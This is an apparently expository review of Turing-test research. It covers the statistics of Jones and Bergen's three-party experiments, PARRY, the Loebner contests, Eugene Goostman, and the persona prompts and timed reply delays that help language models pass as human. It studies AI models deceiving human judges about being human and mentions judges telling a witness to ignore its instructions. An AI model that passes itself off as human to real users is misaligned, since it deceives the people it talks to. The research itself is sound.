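Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. The student judges picked LLaMa as the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%, so it passed under this rule. But the 95% interval runs from 36% to 55%, which includes both an even match with the human rivals and a win rate so low that students would identify the person in nearly two games out of three.

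The rule also makes it easier for a machine to pass when the experiment is small. If LLaMa's true win rate had been 40%, so that judges were right 60% of the time, it would still have passed about one time in three in an experiment with 108 games. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which concerns whether shrunken models perform as well as the originals, notes more generally that no difference is detectable if the evaluation is small enough.

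Researchers who run several tests normally raise each p-value, because each extra test increases the chance of a false positive. In this case a high p-value helps the machine, so as a precaution Jones and Bergen applied the correction in reverse in their preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). This halved LLaMa's p-value with the students to 0.08, still above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

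As a manipulation check, they also required judges to beat ELIZA, which won only 23% of its games. That win rate corresponds to a d' of about 1.0, and LLaMa's 45% with the students to about 0.16. The check therefore shows that judges could detect a difference roughly six times as large as the one in question. A machine somewhat better than ELIZA would make a more informative check. Rahimov and colleagues criticize the test environment as poor because about a quarter of judges failed to spot even ELIZA.

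A larger sample does not resolve Hayes and Ford's worry that the judge failed to look hard enough. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how well GPT-5's answers could be told apart from human ones. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation did this with 92.5% accuracy. People asked to find the human answer in the same material did only a little better than chance.

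An equivalence test addresses the problem of small samples by reversing the burden of proof. The experimenter chooses a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points either side of 50%, and must show that the true rate lies inside it. The usual method combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out rates of 40% or less and the other to rule out rates of 60% or more. At the 5% level, this requires the whole 90% interval to fall within the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses this rule to compare listeners' ratings. LLaMa fails the test with the students because its 90% interval, about 38% to 53%, extends below 40%.

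The number of verdicts needed follows from a short formula. If the true rate is exactly 50% and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, it is:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 214

The first number in the brackets sets the 5% significance level, and the second sets the 80% chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss, and the 0.10 is the margin. Halving the margin to 5 points raises the number of verdicts required to about 857. With 108 verdicts and the 10-point margin, a perfectly matched machine would pass about a third of the time.

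None of the persona-prompted models in the 2026 study meets the 10-point standard with any group of judges. Most miss it because they won too often. In a follow-up with fifteen-minute games, for instance, LLaMa won 84 of 151, with a 90% interval from 49% to 62%. An experimenter who only wants to know whether the machine falls more than 10 points short of 50% can use only one of the two tests. Every persona-prompted model then passes except LLaMa with the students.

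*BEAGLE* (2026), which presents a program that imitates students' work, is unusual in running an equivalence test on d' itself. Judges had a d' of 0.15, which the test found equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.3 (p = 0.038). The 90% interval runs from just above zero to almost 0.29, so the evidence favors a small difference over none. With a margin of 0.2, the test would not have shown equivalence.

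### Repeated judges and pooled groups

BEAGLE's 852 verdicts came from only 71 people, twelve each. The sample-size calculations above assume that every verdict is independent. But a judge who has noticed a giveaway will keep using it, so her later verdicts add less information than verdicts from new judges would. A common approximation divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per judge and ρ is the correlation between one judge's results. A correlation of 0.05 would reduce the 852 verdicts to the equivalent of about 550 independent ones, and the equivalence test would fail. The published standard error matches what independent verdicts would give.

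The simplest remedy is to take one verdict from each judge, as in the 2024 study. In the three-party study's five-minute games, each judge gave up to four verdicts, but at most one on each persona-prompted model. Each human witness also played up to four games, so one unconvincing person could lose several games to the machines. In their GPT-5 experiment, Zhao and colleagues took one verdict from each of 1,920 people, but those verdicts covered only 120 pairs of answers, so one unusual pair could affect sixteen verdicts.

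Yan and colleagues collected two verdicts from each participant and adjusted their regression analyses for the repetition. They also calculated a separate d' for each participant, found that the values clustered around zero, and concluded that the average did not hide a minority of good detectors. Two verdicts per person are far too few to show that, because someone who can always recognise an AI agent will get the same score as someone who guesses correctly twice.

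Averages can also hide differences between groups. LLaMa's 45% came from psychology students at one university. Among people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, it won 65% of its games. If the two groups were alike, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand experiments. Across both groups, LLaMa won 139 of 247 games, or 56%, but that figure depends on how many people the researchers recruited from each. If students had judged a thousand games and Prolific participants a hundred, the same two win rates would average 47%, and LLaMa would appear to have done worse than its human rivals instead of better.

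### A machine that wins too often

With its persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games, or 73%. Every game had one person and one machine, so reversing every verdict would have identified the human 73% of the time. In signal detection terms, the judges' sensitivity (d') was about −0.86. Laubrock points out that response bias can't push sensitivity below zero, because it shifts the threshold equally for every witness. A negative value means that the judge has detected a real difference between the witnesses but misinterprets which one is the human. GPT-4 made this mistake when Zhao and colleagues had it judge which answer was human. It chose the longer answer, which was more often the machine's.

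On a strict reading, GPT-4.5 did not pass. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) holds that a machine passes Turing's test when judges can't distinguish it from a human, not when they misidentify it, and a witness that judges pick as the human 73% of the time is distinguishable. Rahimov and colleagues go further and argue that a machine should never score above 50%, so human accuracy below that level is a sign of a badly run experiment. Their argument doesn't work for the study they were writing about, the two-party study of 2024, because its judges leaned towards answering "human". They were right about GPT-4 only 46% of the time, but they called real people human even more often. The argument is stronger against the three-party result, but GPT-4.5 won 69% of games with students and 76% with Prolific workers. Because both groups made the same error so consistently, the cause looks more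 like a shared false idea of how people type than a fault in the procedure.

Reversing her verdicts would not help a judge much if she didn't know which machine she faced. Against ELIZA, she would then be right only 23% of the time. Jones and Bergen also gave no feedback between rounds, so judges could not discover their mistake.

Jones and Bergen answer the objection by pointing out that people differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed for the verdict, one might well win most of the games because of personality or writing style, and the winner would be no less human for it. A successful machine therefore only needs to seem more human than most of the people it competes against. Jones and Bergen add that their human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Giunti also counts scores above 50% as passes.

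The reply shows that a high win rate alone cannot expose a machine, since an unusually convincing person might have one too. But the data show that GPT-4.5 did not perform like a person picked at random from either group. Whether it performed like some of them is still unknown, because the human witnesses never competed against each other and four games each are too few to measure anyone's personal win rate. An experimenter could settle this by running many games between pairs of people and counting how many of them win 73% or more. If a fair number do, GPT-4.5 is within the human range, but if almost nobody does, winning that often is itself a sign of a machine.

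## Public contests from PARRY to Eugene Goostman

Before language models, the programs that did best in blind tests relied heavily on stock replies. They did well when the rules, or the character they played, excused bad answers. PARRY, the earliest well-known case, came from a research laboratory, but later contest entrants used the same advantage.

### PARRY and the paranoid patient

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built PARRY to simulate a patient with paranoia. The program scanned each question for words and phrases suggesting that the interviewer meant harm. An insult raised a variable for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and mistrust rose with both. PARRY then picked a ready-made reply to match those levels, such as a hostile question when anger was high. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with its current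 topic or started a new one.

*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports the first test, in which eight psychiatrists interviewed a real patient and a version of PARRY by teletype and rated how paranoid each seemed. The researchers did not tell the psychiatrists about the program, because in their experience interviewers who know about a program stop asking about paranoia and try to expose it. A team member corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before PARRY received their questions. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts. Of the 41 judges, 20 found the patient more paranoid, 15 found PARRY more paranoid and six gave equal ratings.

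That result concerns paranoia and is weak evidence of whether PARRY seemed human. Colby and Hilf (1972) tested that directly in a follow-up, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...*. They sent pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 members of a computing society, and asked which was which. Of those who replied, 21 of 41 psychiatrists (51%) and 32 of 67 computer scientists (48%) were right, about what guessing would produce. But only eight psychiatrists had conducted the interviews, and none of them had been trying to expose a machine. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both fields could question it themselves.

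In a later test, the judges asked the questions themselves. *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test* (Rapp, 1990), a post on the early internet forum Usenet, summarises Colby's 1981 account of it. Ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY for 30 to 60 minutes, and five identified PARRY correctly. With so few judges, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The post also includes an exchange outside PARRY's main subjects, in which the interviewer asked how it would pay for rent and food outside the hospital and PARRY replied that it was about eight o'clock.

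PARRY's character made non sequiturs less damaging. In the 1971 test, one psychiatrist asked whether it had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't answer the question but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Three clinicians who tried early versions had diagnosed brain damage, and Colby and colleagues attributed that diagnosis to the program's poor grasp of English.

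A hypothetical example shows how much playing a disturbed character can help a program pass as human. Suppose the program gives irrelevant answers to 30% of questions, an ordinary person to 2% and a paranoid patient to 25%. An irrelevant answer is then fifteen times as likely from the program as from the ordinary person, but only 1.2 times as likely from the program as from the patient. A judge comparing the program with the patient would need about fifteen irrelevant answers to get as much evidence as one provides when the comparison is with an ordinary person.

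### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the first public contest and put up the prize money. Grants from the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation paid the running costs. The contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised it, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee. No program of the time could handle free conversation, so the committee limited each witness to one topic (Zimmer, 1992). Judges had to keep to that topic and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The best program each year would win $1,500, and the first to pass an unrestricted test would win $100,000.

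The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who served as a referee, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the committee found its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and wanted people with no special expertise in computing. It had planned for four human witnesses alongside six programs, but equipment failures left only two of the people. The delay and the press's deadlines also cut the time with each witness from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human-like, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

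On average, the judges ranked both people above every program, but five of the ten judged the best program, by Joseph Weintraub, to be human. In total, the judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of their 60 verdicts on the six programs. Of the other three mistakes, two were about Colby's new program, which discussed relationship problems, and one was about a program that simulated a seven-year-old.

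The scoring may have caused some of these errors. Judges knew that at least two witnesses were human. Since exactly two were, any judge who classified a person as a machine also had to classify a program as human to reach two. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, though that is still a quarter of the total.

Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic. When a judge asked for a joke to lift the clouds, his program remarked on the weather and then repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns changed. A judge could take this for whimsy, but it would have looked like a fault in a conversation about burgundy wines, another entrant's topic. Shieber called the strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for spotting the loophole. Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, had already parodied the strategy by announcing a simulation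 of an autistic patient that needed only a typewriter with no computer attached, because it never replied.

After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it. He also suggested repeating a question several times. The rule against trickery barred the judges from using either method.

### Shieber's springs and Loebner's defence

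Shieber argued that a technology prize works only when its goal lies just beyond what is possible. His model was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, established in 1959, when the basic science was ready, and won in 1977. He imagined a similar prize in 1492, with a contest every year. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the prize committee announces that flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same about AI after the 1991 contest. Shieber thought any test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward tricks such as random typing errors. He proposed awarding the money for important discoveries instead.

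Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose was to develop the test itself, which people had discussed for decades without running, and that he also hoped to advance AI. He insisted on a contest and a winner every year so that entrants could plan for the long term, and he argued that weak early winners would encourage others to enter. He also suggested that work on the springs might have led to an earlier theory of stress and strain and to more comfortable coaches.

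The list of winners supports Shieber's doubt that the prize would advance AI. Weintraub won four of the first five contests, and Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won five between 2013 and 2019. A guaranteed annual prize for the best program gives little extra reward for spending ten years on a better method. Language models came from research on predicting text, not from the contest. Loebner has a stronger case on his first purpose, since running the test exposed problems with the rules and the witnesses that are easy to miss on paper.

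The contest dropped its topic restriction in 1995. The whole prize committee later resigned, as Loebner (2001) recalled in a message to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. After the resignations, Loebner required the winner of the top prize to handle sound and pictures too. In a letter to Salon (2003), he asked critics how the contest now differed from the exercise Turing described.

The judges still had very little time. In 2003 they had five minutes with each witness, and in 2008 and 2009 they had five minutes for a person and a program together. Elbot won in 2008 under this format, fooling three of twelve judges. Each pair got 25 minutes starting in 2010. Even so, the programs of the 1990s were weak enough for judges to expose in a short test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges could easily detect them with questions that were not very subtle.

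The 2019 contest was no longer blind. Members of the public, including schoolchildren, talked to seventeen chatbots over four days and knew that none was human. Loebner had died by then, the money ran out, and the contests ended without anyone having won the top prize.

### The confederate effect

Contest organisers called the hidden human witnesses "confederates", and mistaking one for a machine is called the confederate effect. Cynthia Clay, a confederate at the 1991 contest, talked about Shakespeare. Shieber counted three of the ten judges who took her for a computer, while Epstein counted two. At least one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

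That judge was right that few people know Shakespeare as well as Clay did, but drew the wrong conclusion, because none of the programs in the room could have shown such knowledge. Clay was also asked why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees worried about whether this was still on topic, she answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare. A judge who thinks of computers as stores of facts may take such an answer as a sign of a program, although a lack of knowledge was much more likely to expose ELIZA-style programs.

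The effect also appeared at the 2003 contest, where nine judges scored two people and eight programs. Both people scored higher than the winning program, Jabberwock, but their averages of 3.87 and 3.67 were below 4, the score for "probably a human". One judge rated the man "definitely a machine" and Jabberwock "probably a human".

For *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, Shah and Henry gave four of the 2003 transcripts to 99 children and students, one transcript each. Of the 31 who read one of the man's conversations, 19 thought he was a machine. In another of his conversations, the judge had called him "definitely a machine". Of the 25 who read that one, four agreed and 19 thought the judge was a machine. An eleven-year-old suspected the man "because he knows a lot", the same objection that had been made to Clay. Shah and Henry chose conversations in which judges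 had mistaken people for machines or Jabberwock for a person, so their figures can't show how common the effect is, but they do show that the same man can seem human in one five-minute conversation and mechanical in another.

Shah and Henry suggest that boredom or tiredness may make confederates write more stiffly. Whatever the cause, if a judge in a three-party test mistakes the human confederate for the machine, the machine wins.

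### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. The thirty judges included an AI professor, a member of the House of Lords and an actor from the comedy *Red Dwarf*. Each judge had five five-minute sessions, typing with a different program and a hidden person in each. Ten judges, or 33%, thought that Eugene Goostman was human. This chatbot, which three programmers began developing in 2001, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, with a pet guinea pig and a gynaecologist for a father.

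Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Goostman had beaten the 30% in Turing's forecast, and Warwick added that the event had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, had been independently verified and had let the judges talk about anything. The lack of restrictions distinguishes the result from Weintraub's in 1991, when his program fooled half the judges. It distinguishes the result less clearly from that of the chatbot Cleverbot, which got 59% of 1,334 votes at a festival in 2011, though most of those votes came from the audience.

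Critics objected that Turing had offered 30% as a prediction, not a pass mark. The margin was also thin, since Goostman would have scored 27% if two of the ten judges it fooled had changed their minds. With thirty judges, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 51%. The same program had scored 29% at a contest in 2012, and chance alone could easily explain the difference. If each judge had to choose between the program and the person, 33% was also below the 50% expected from guessing.

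Goostman's character also drew complaints. Vladimir Veselov, one of the programmers, explained that a thirteen-year-old is neither too old nor too young for gaps in his knowledge to seem natural. Judges could attribute the boy's ignorance to his age and his grammatical mistakes to his being Ukrainian. PARRY's persona had similarly excused its flaws, but PARRY was at least compared with real paranoid patients. The equivalent for Goostman would be a comparison with a Ukrainian teenager writing in English.

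Still, Goostman's persona as a thirteen-year-old boy could not explain all of its answers. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, Goostman answered something between two and four, maybe three, with a smiley. A real boy of that age knows the answer, although he might joke about it. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought that such wit could fool an untrained judge, but that the constant deflection becomes obvious to anyone who knows how the program works.

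The short conversations made deflection more effective. Goostman told Aaronson it couldn't decide whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, then said it had forgotten to ask where he was from. A judge who politely answers uses up one of the few turns available in five minutes shared between two witnesses. The result is good evidence that a program like this can fool a sizeable minority of people under such conditions, a much weaker claim than the one Warwick announced.

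### Tactics and rates

Contests provide good evidence about tactics because they leave transcripts, and entrants often explain what they did. The transcripts also show how programs break down. In 1991, for example, Weintraub's program copied a judge's complaint that it was being difficult and ended its reply with "aren't i?"

Dennett told Shieber that for a long time the Loebner Prize would teach researchers little about AI but something about social psychology. Shieber doubted even this, because the contest was not designed as a controlled experiment. In his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett maintained that the contests had produced important and unexpected observations. Clay's case supports him, since a single mistake, along with the judge's reason for it, is enough to reveal a false belief about machines.

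Shieber's objection is much stronger when applied to rates. In 2011 the Loebner Prize added a second panel of young judges, who saw the same four finalist programs as the main panel. The main panel ranked Rosette first and Tutor last, but the young judges ranked Rosette last and Tutor joint first.

The conditions also changed from one contest to the next. The best program fooled 50% of the judges in 1991, 25% in 2008 and 33% in 2014, but the 1991 judges had seven minutes on a single topic, while the later judges divided five minutes between a program and a person. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether chatbots became more convincing over those 23 years.

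## Controlled experiments with live conversation

In three-party experiments published in May 2026, Jones and Bergen found that judges picked a coached language model as the human, over the real person, in nearly three out of four games. Other researchers using much the same design have found that judges correctly identified the machine 71%, 90% or 97% of the time. Most of this gap comes from the experimenters' instructions to the machine, and some of the rest comes from differences in the judges and in the people the machine competed against.

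### Two chat windows and five minutes

For their first experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, who received course credit. They then repeated it with 158 Prolific workers, who received $13.75 for about fifty minutes. They registered their hypotheses in advance both times. They planned for each participant to play eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, and never to meet the same person twice.

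The judge saw two chat windows side by side and wrote first in each. Nobody could paste in text, write more than 300 characters at a time or send a second message before getting a reply. After five minutes, or earlier if she had made up her mind, the judge chose the witness she thought was human, rated her confidence on a slider and gave a reason. The two experiments produced 1,023 usable games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so a typical witness replied only about four times.

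The software delayed the machines' replies so that their speed would not give them away. The preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gives the delay in seconds:

delay = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the message before it) + a random pause

The 0.3 represents typing time at about 40 words a minute, the 0.03 represents reading time, and the pause represents thinking time. Both rates vary slightly from one message to the next. A 40-character answer to a 40-character question takes about 14 seconds plus the pause, and a 150-character answer takes about 47 seconds. A machine that writes short messages therefore replies quickly and fits more turns into five minutes. The judge could learn nothing from the "typing" animation, because it started two to five seconds after her message whether or not anyone was typing.

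Each judge was scheduled to chat with four machines in random order: GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt, one of these two models without the prompt, and either ELIZA or OpenAI's older GPT-4o as a weak baseline.

| Machine witness | Persona prompt | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) |
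| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) |

Every machine did 6 to 21 points worse with the students. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on what they shared with the human witness, such as current slang and knowledge of places to eat on campus. The machines' prompts included the psychology department's course schedule, but this gave them much less local knowledge than a student has. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

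Judges' confidence was also an unreliable guide to their accuracy. The preprint reports that more confident verdicts were more often correct against ELIZA and GPT-4o, but less often correct against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

### Fifteen minutes

To find out whether judges had run out of time, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with fifteen-minute games that nobody could end early. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

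Jones and Bergen conclude that the earlier results did not depend on time pressure. This is broadly right, since both persona-prompted models still won more than half their games, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa had won 65% of the short games and ELIZA 27%, and both rates were about ten points lower with the longer limit. Either drop alone could easily be chance, though two of that size together would be fairly unusual. Within the five-minute experiments, judges also did better against LLaMa in games that lasted longer. The effect of time on the strongest model's win rate is unknown, because GPT-4.5's 76% and GPT-5's 59% differ in both model and time limit.

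### What the persona prompt added

The persona prompt told the model to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen compared five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study with visitors to a public version of the game, then kept the prompt and the two models that had done best. The best of many scores is usually partly due to luck, but that does not inflate the 73%, which comes from new games with new judges. The 73% describes only the best combination the researchers had found, and GPT-4.5 does much worse with an ordinary prompt.

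Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. The shorter prompt still told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. Both prompts also contained the rules that the human players had read, news from after the model's training, and details such as the Prolific fee. The software then added a common American name, a home city and the time remaining. The persona prompt therefore added only a character and a way of typing, but these doubled GPT-4.5's win rate.

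One might ask whether the model passed the test or the people who wrote its prompt did. The 2025 preprint called this "a distinction without a difference". The 2026 paper defends that answer at more length, arguing that every AI system, including ELIZA, follows some human instructions, and that a language model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. It adds that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. It also argues that a machine cannot pass a three-party test by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets.

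The first two arguments are a good answer to the objection that a prompted model has not really passed. But Jones and Bergen concede that the models had the rules of the game, including what counted as winning, and could not work out how to play it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take". None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026, which may need less help.

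The third argument is the weakest, because GPT-4.5 went into each game with tested advice on how to seem human to strangers, while the human witnesses had only the rules. Jones and Bergen think coached people might keep up with the model. An experimenter could test this by giving half of the human witnesses the same persona and comparing their results with those of the rest. Until someone does, the 73% reflects both how well the model imitates people and how good the advice was.

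### Experiments in which judges found the machine

In the controlled two-party study of 2024, GPT-4 also used a persona, and judges called it human 54% of the time. Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4o reached 77% with a persona prompt in related research. Without a persona, GPT-4o won only about a fifth of the three-party games.

Diane Proudfoot had complained that no reported test met Turing's specifications, and she then helped run one that was meant to. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) put students and others at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in separate rooms. The judge sat between two laptops, one for each witness, and stuck a note on each to record her verdict. There was no time limit. The researchers kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the games with the machine because Turing had wanted judges who were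 not experts. They also ran the game between a man and a woman that opens Turing's 1950 paper, using it as a benchmark in line with Copeland's reading of the paper.

Temtsin and colleagues analysed 37 games in which judges tried to tell a man from a woman, and 37 in which they tried to tell a person from GPT-4-Turbo. Judges were right in 16 (43%) of the man-and-woman games and 36 (97%) of the games with GPT-4-Turbo, so the machine failed by a wide margin. Because 43% is not significantly different from guessing, Temtsin and colleagues suggest that later experimenters could skip the man-and-woman game and use 50% as the standard. That would save a lot of work, but a result from 37 games is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 59%.

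Their machine also had a persona, though an odd one. The prompt made it a Canterbury student with a unisex name who often made grammatical errors, but also told it to answer in formal language and seldom ask a question in return. This was very different from the slangy nineteen-year-old in San Diego. The prompt also asked the model to wait before answering, to imitate thinking and typing. A language model can't do that on its own. The program running it has to delay the message, and the paper doesn't describe a program that did. If the replies arrived at once, their speed and formality would have made the machine easy to spot.

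Jones and Bergen's table shows how much the persona, the judges and the model can change the win rate. GPT-4.5 with its persona beat the human witness in 76% of games judged by Prolific workers. Without the persona, it won 42% with Prolific judges and 28% with student judges. GPT-4o, also without a persona and judged by students, won 17%. The win rate fell from 76% to 17% without longer games, and 17% is not far from the 3% that GPT-4-Turbo achieved in New Zealand. The 17% comes from 54 games and the 3% from 37, so chance could account for part of the remaining gap.

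The prompt makes the largest difference in that sequence, at 33 points, followed by the judges at 14 and the model at 11, though these sizes would change if the steps came in another order. Model age alone is a poor guide, since without a persona LLaMa did about as well as the newer GPT-4.5. Game length also explains less than one might expect. The New Zealand games against the machine averaged 14 minutes, about the same as the long games in which GPT-5 and LLaMa won more than half the time. Temtsin and colleagues found no relationship between game length and the judge's success, but there was only one wrong verdict in the machine games, so success barely varied.

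The philosopher Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría obtained a similar result in 2025 with ten games over WhatsApp. According to a summary by Rahimov and colleagues, the games lasted about seven minutes each and judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine. The judges said they recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person, which a persona prompt is meant to prevent. Giunti objects that such limited data cannot support the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test. Guessing is an unlikely explanation for the result, since judges who guessed would get nine or more right about 1% of the time. But ten games are too few to estimate the machine's true win rate precisely, and it could be close to zero or as high as 45%.

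Rahimov and colleagues changed the incentives in their stricter test by paying the judge and the human witness $0.50 each for taking part and another $0.50 each if the judge was right. This made them partners, as in Turing's game. Each read only the instructions for their own role. Conversations typically ran to 14 messages, compared with eight in the San Diego test, although both tests had a five-minute limit.

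Judges in this test found the machine in 27 of 29 games when it had no persona and in 22 of 31 when it had one. But the machine was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 405 billion for the LLaMa used in San Diego. Rahimov and colleagues conclude that a better-designed test restores the judge's advantage. They may be right, but a model this small might well have lost in San Diego too. Even this small model did better with a persona, winning 29% of its games instead of 7%. None of these studies tried a strong model with a well-tested persona against two people who both earn more if the judge gets it right, which is the combination that would settle the question.

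More recent results vary just as widely. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put several people and several AIs into group chats, where people told the two apart with 72% accuracy. The AIs' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish test in which only 47% of judges' final verdicts were correct.

### The human witnesses

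A machine's win rate in a three-party test depends on how hard the human witnesses try to convince the judge. The witnesses in San Diego had little reason to try hard, since they received the same credit or fee whether or not they succeeded. They also took no quiz to check that they understood the game. Temtsin and colleagues asked participants to state their role before starting, and still discarded 8 of 84 games because a participant had misunderstood their role. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* describes a looser filter, which removed a game only if the judge had exchanged fewer than two messages with either witness.

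An online forum commenter who analyzed the open data argued that this largely decided the result. According to the commenter, many of GPT-4.5's wins came against people who said little or nothing, the model answered about three times as fast as people, and people began to beat it after sending seven or eight replies.

The claim about speed fits the delay formula. The machine takes about eight seconds, plus the pause, to give a twenty-character answer to a forty-character question, and few people could read the question, think and type an answer much faster. Short conversations also seem to have been common. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the San Diego transcripts to test machine judges, set a minimum length to get enough "conversational depth" and kept 557 pairs of dialogues from the five-minute games, little more than half of the total.

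The claim about seven or eight replies looks weaker. A typical witness in the five-minute games sent about four messages, so those who sent eight were a quick and willing minority who might have won anyway. In the fifteen-minute games the typical witness sent about eleven, and GPT-5 and LLaMa still won more than half the time. Jones and Bergen also found that the number of messages in those games, measured as either the average or the minimum for the game, had no detectable effect on whether the judge was right. The long games left out GPT-4.5, so these results don't refute the commenter's claim about that model, but they make it unlikely that more time to answer would be enough for people to beat any such model.

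ELIZA's results put a limit on how much unresponsive witnesses can explain. Because the software assigned the machines at random, ELIZA should have met about the same share of hopeless human rivals as GPT-4.5 did. If a person is so unresponsive that any machine would beat them, ELIZA wins those games as well, and ELIZA won only 23% of its games in all. Suppose, then, that 23% of the human witnesses were hopeless. GPT-4.5's win rate against everyone else would be:

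(0.73 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23) ≈ 0.65

On the same assumption, LLaMa's win rate falls from 56% to about 43%. Witnesses who would lose even to ELIZA might therefore explain LLaMa's winning record, but GPT-4.5 would still win comfortably against the others. The calculation does not account for witnesses who could beat ELIZA but were too dull to beat a machine with better small talk. Finding out how many there were would require testing witnesses who had a real incentive to do well.

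Rahimov and colleagues also object that playing both roles, with the instructions for both given together, may have confused participants in the San Diego experiments, which is plausible. They add that judges got worse from round to round, which would be suspicious in a well-run test. But the preprint reports that Prolific workers became more accurate as they played and that students showed no significant trend.

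### Longer tests and the Kurzweil-Kapor bet

Jones and Bergen would like tests to last an hour or several hours, use experts in AI or psychology as judges, pay them for correct verdicts and let them practice with feedback. Temtsin and colleagues suggest a limit of 24 to 34 minutes if experimenters need one, based on how long their judges took when nobody hurried them. Rahimov and colleagues would let both witnesses use the internet and other AIs, and would choose a specialist such as a software engineer as the human witness.

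Longer conversations could expose a machine that seems evenly matched with a person after five minutes, partly for statistical reasons. If each exchange gives judges a little independent evidence, their sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of exchanges. Student judges picked the person over LLaMa in 55% of five-minute games. Two hours with each witness would give them 48 times as long, and if evidence kept arriving at the same rate, they would be right about 79% of the time.

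This reasoning assumes that the judge's evidence leads her toward the right answer. If she thinks slang is a sign of a human, more slang from the chatbot will make her surer of the wrong answer. Prolific workers preferred LLaMa in 65% of the five-minute games, and three times as much of the same misleading evidence should have raised that to about 74%, but it fell to 56%. Some of the fall may be chance, but it hints that judges with more time find better clues, not just more misleading ones.

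The argument for experts has less evidence so far. Judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, did not do reliably better in any of Jones and Bergen's experiments. However, reading about models or using them for work does not give people practice at telling them from humans, and the judges learned which of their verdicts were right only after their last game. Training may help, because judges rarely used the tactics associated with the most accurate verdicts, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore its instructions.

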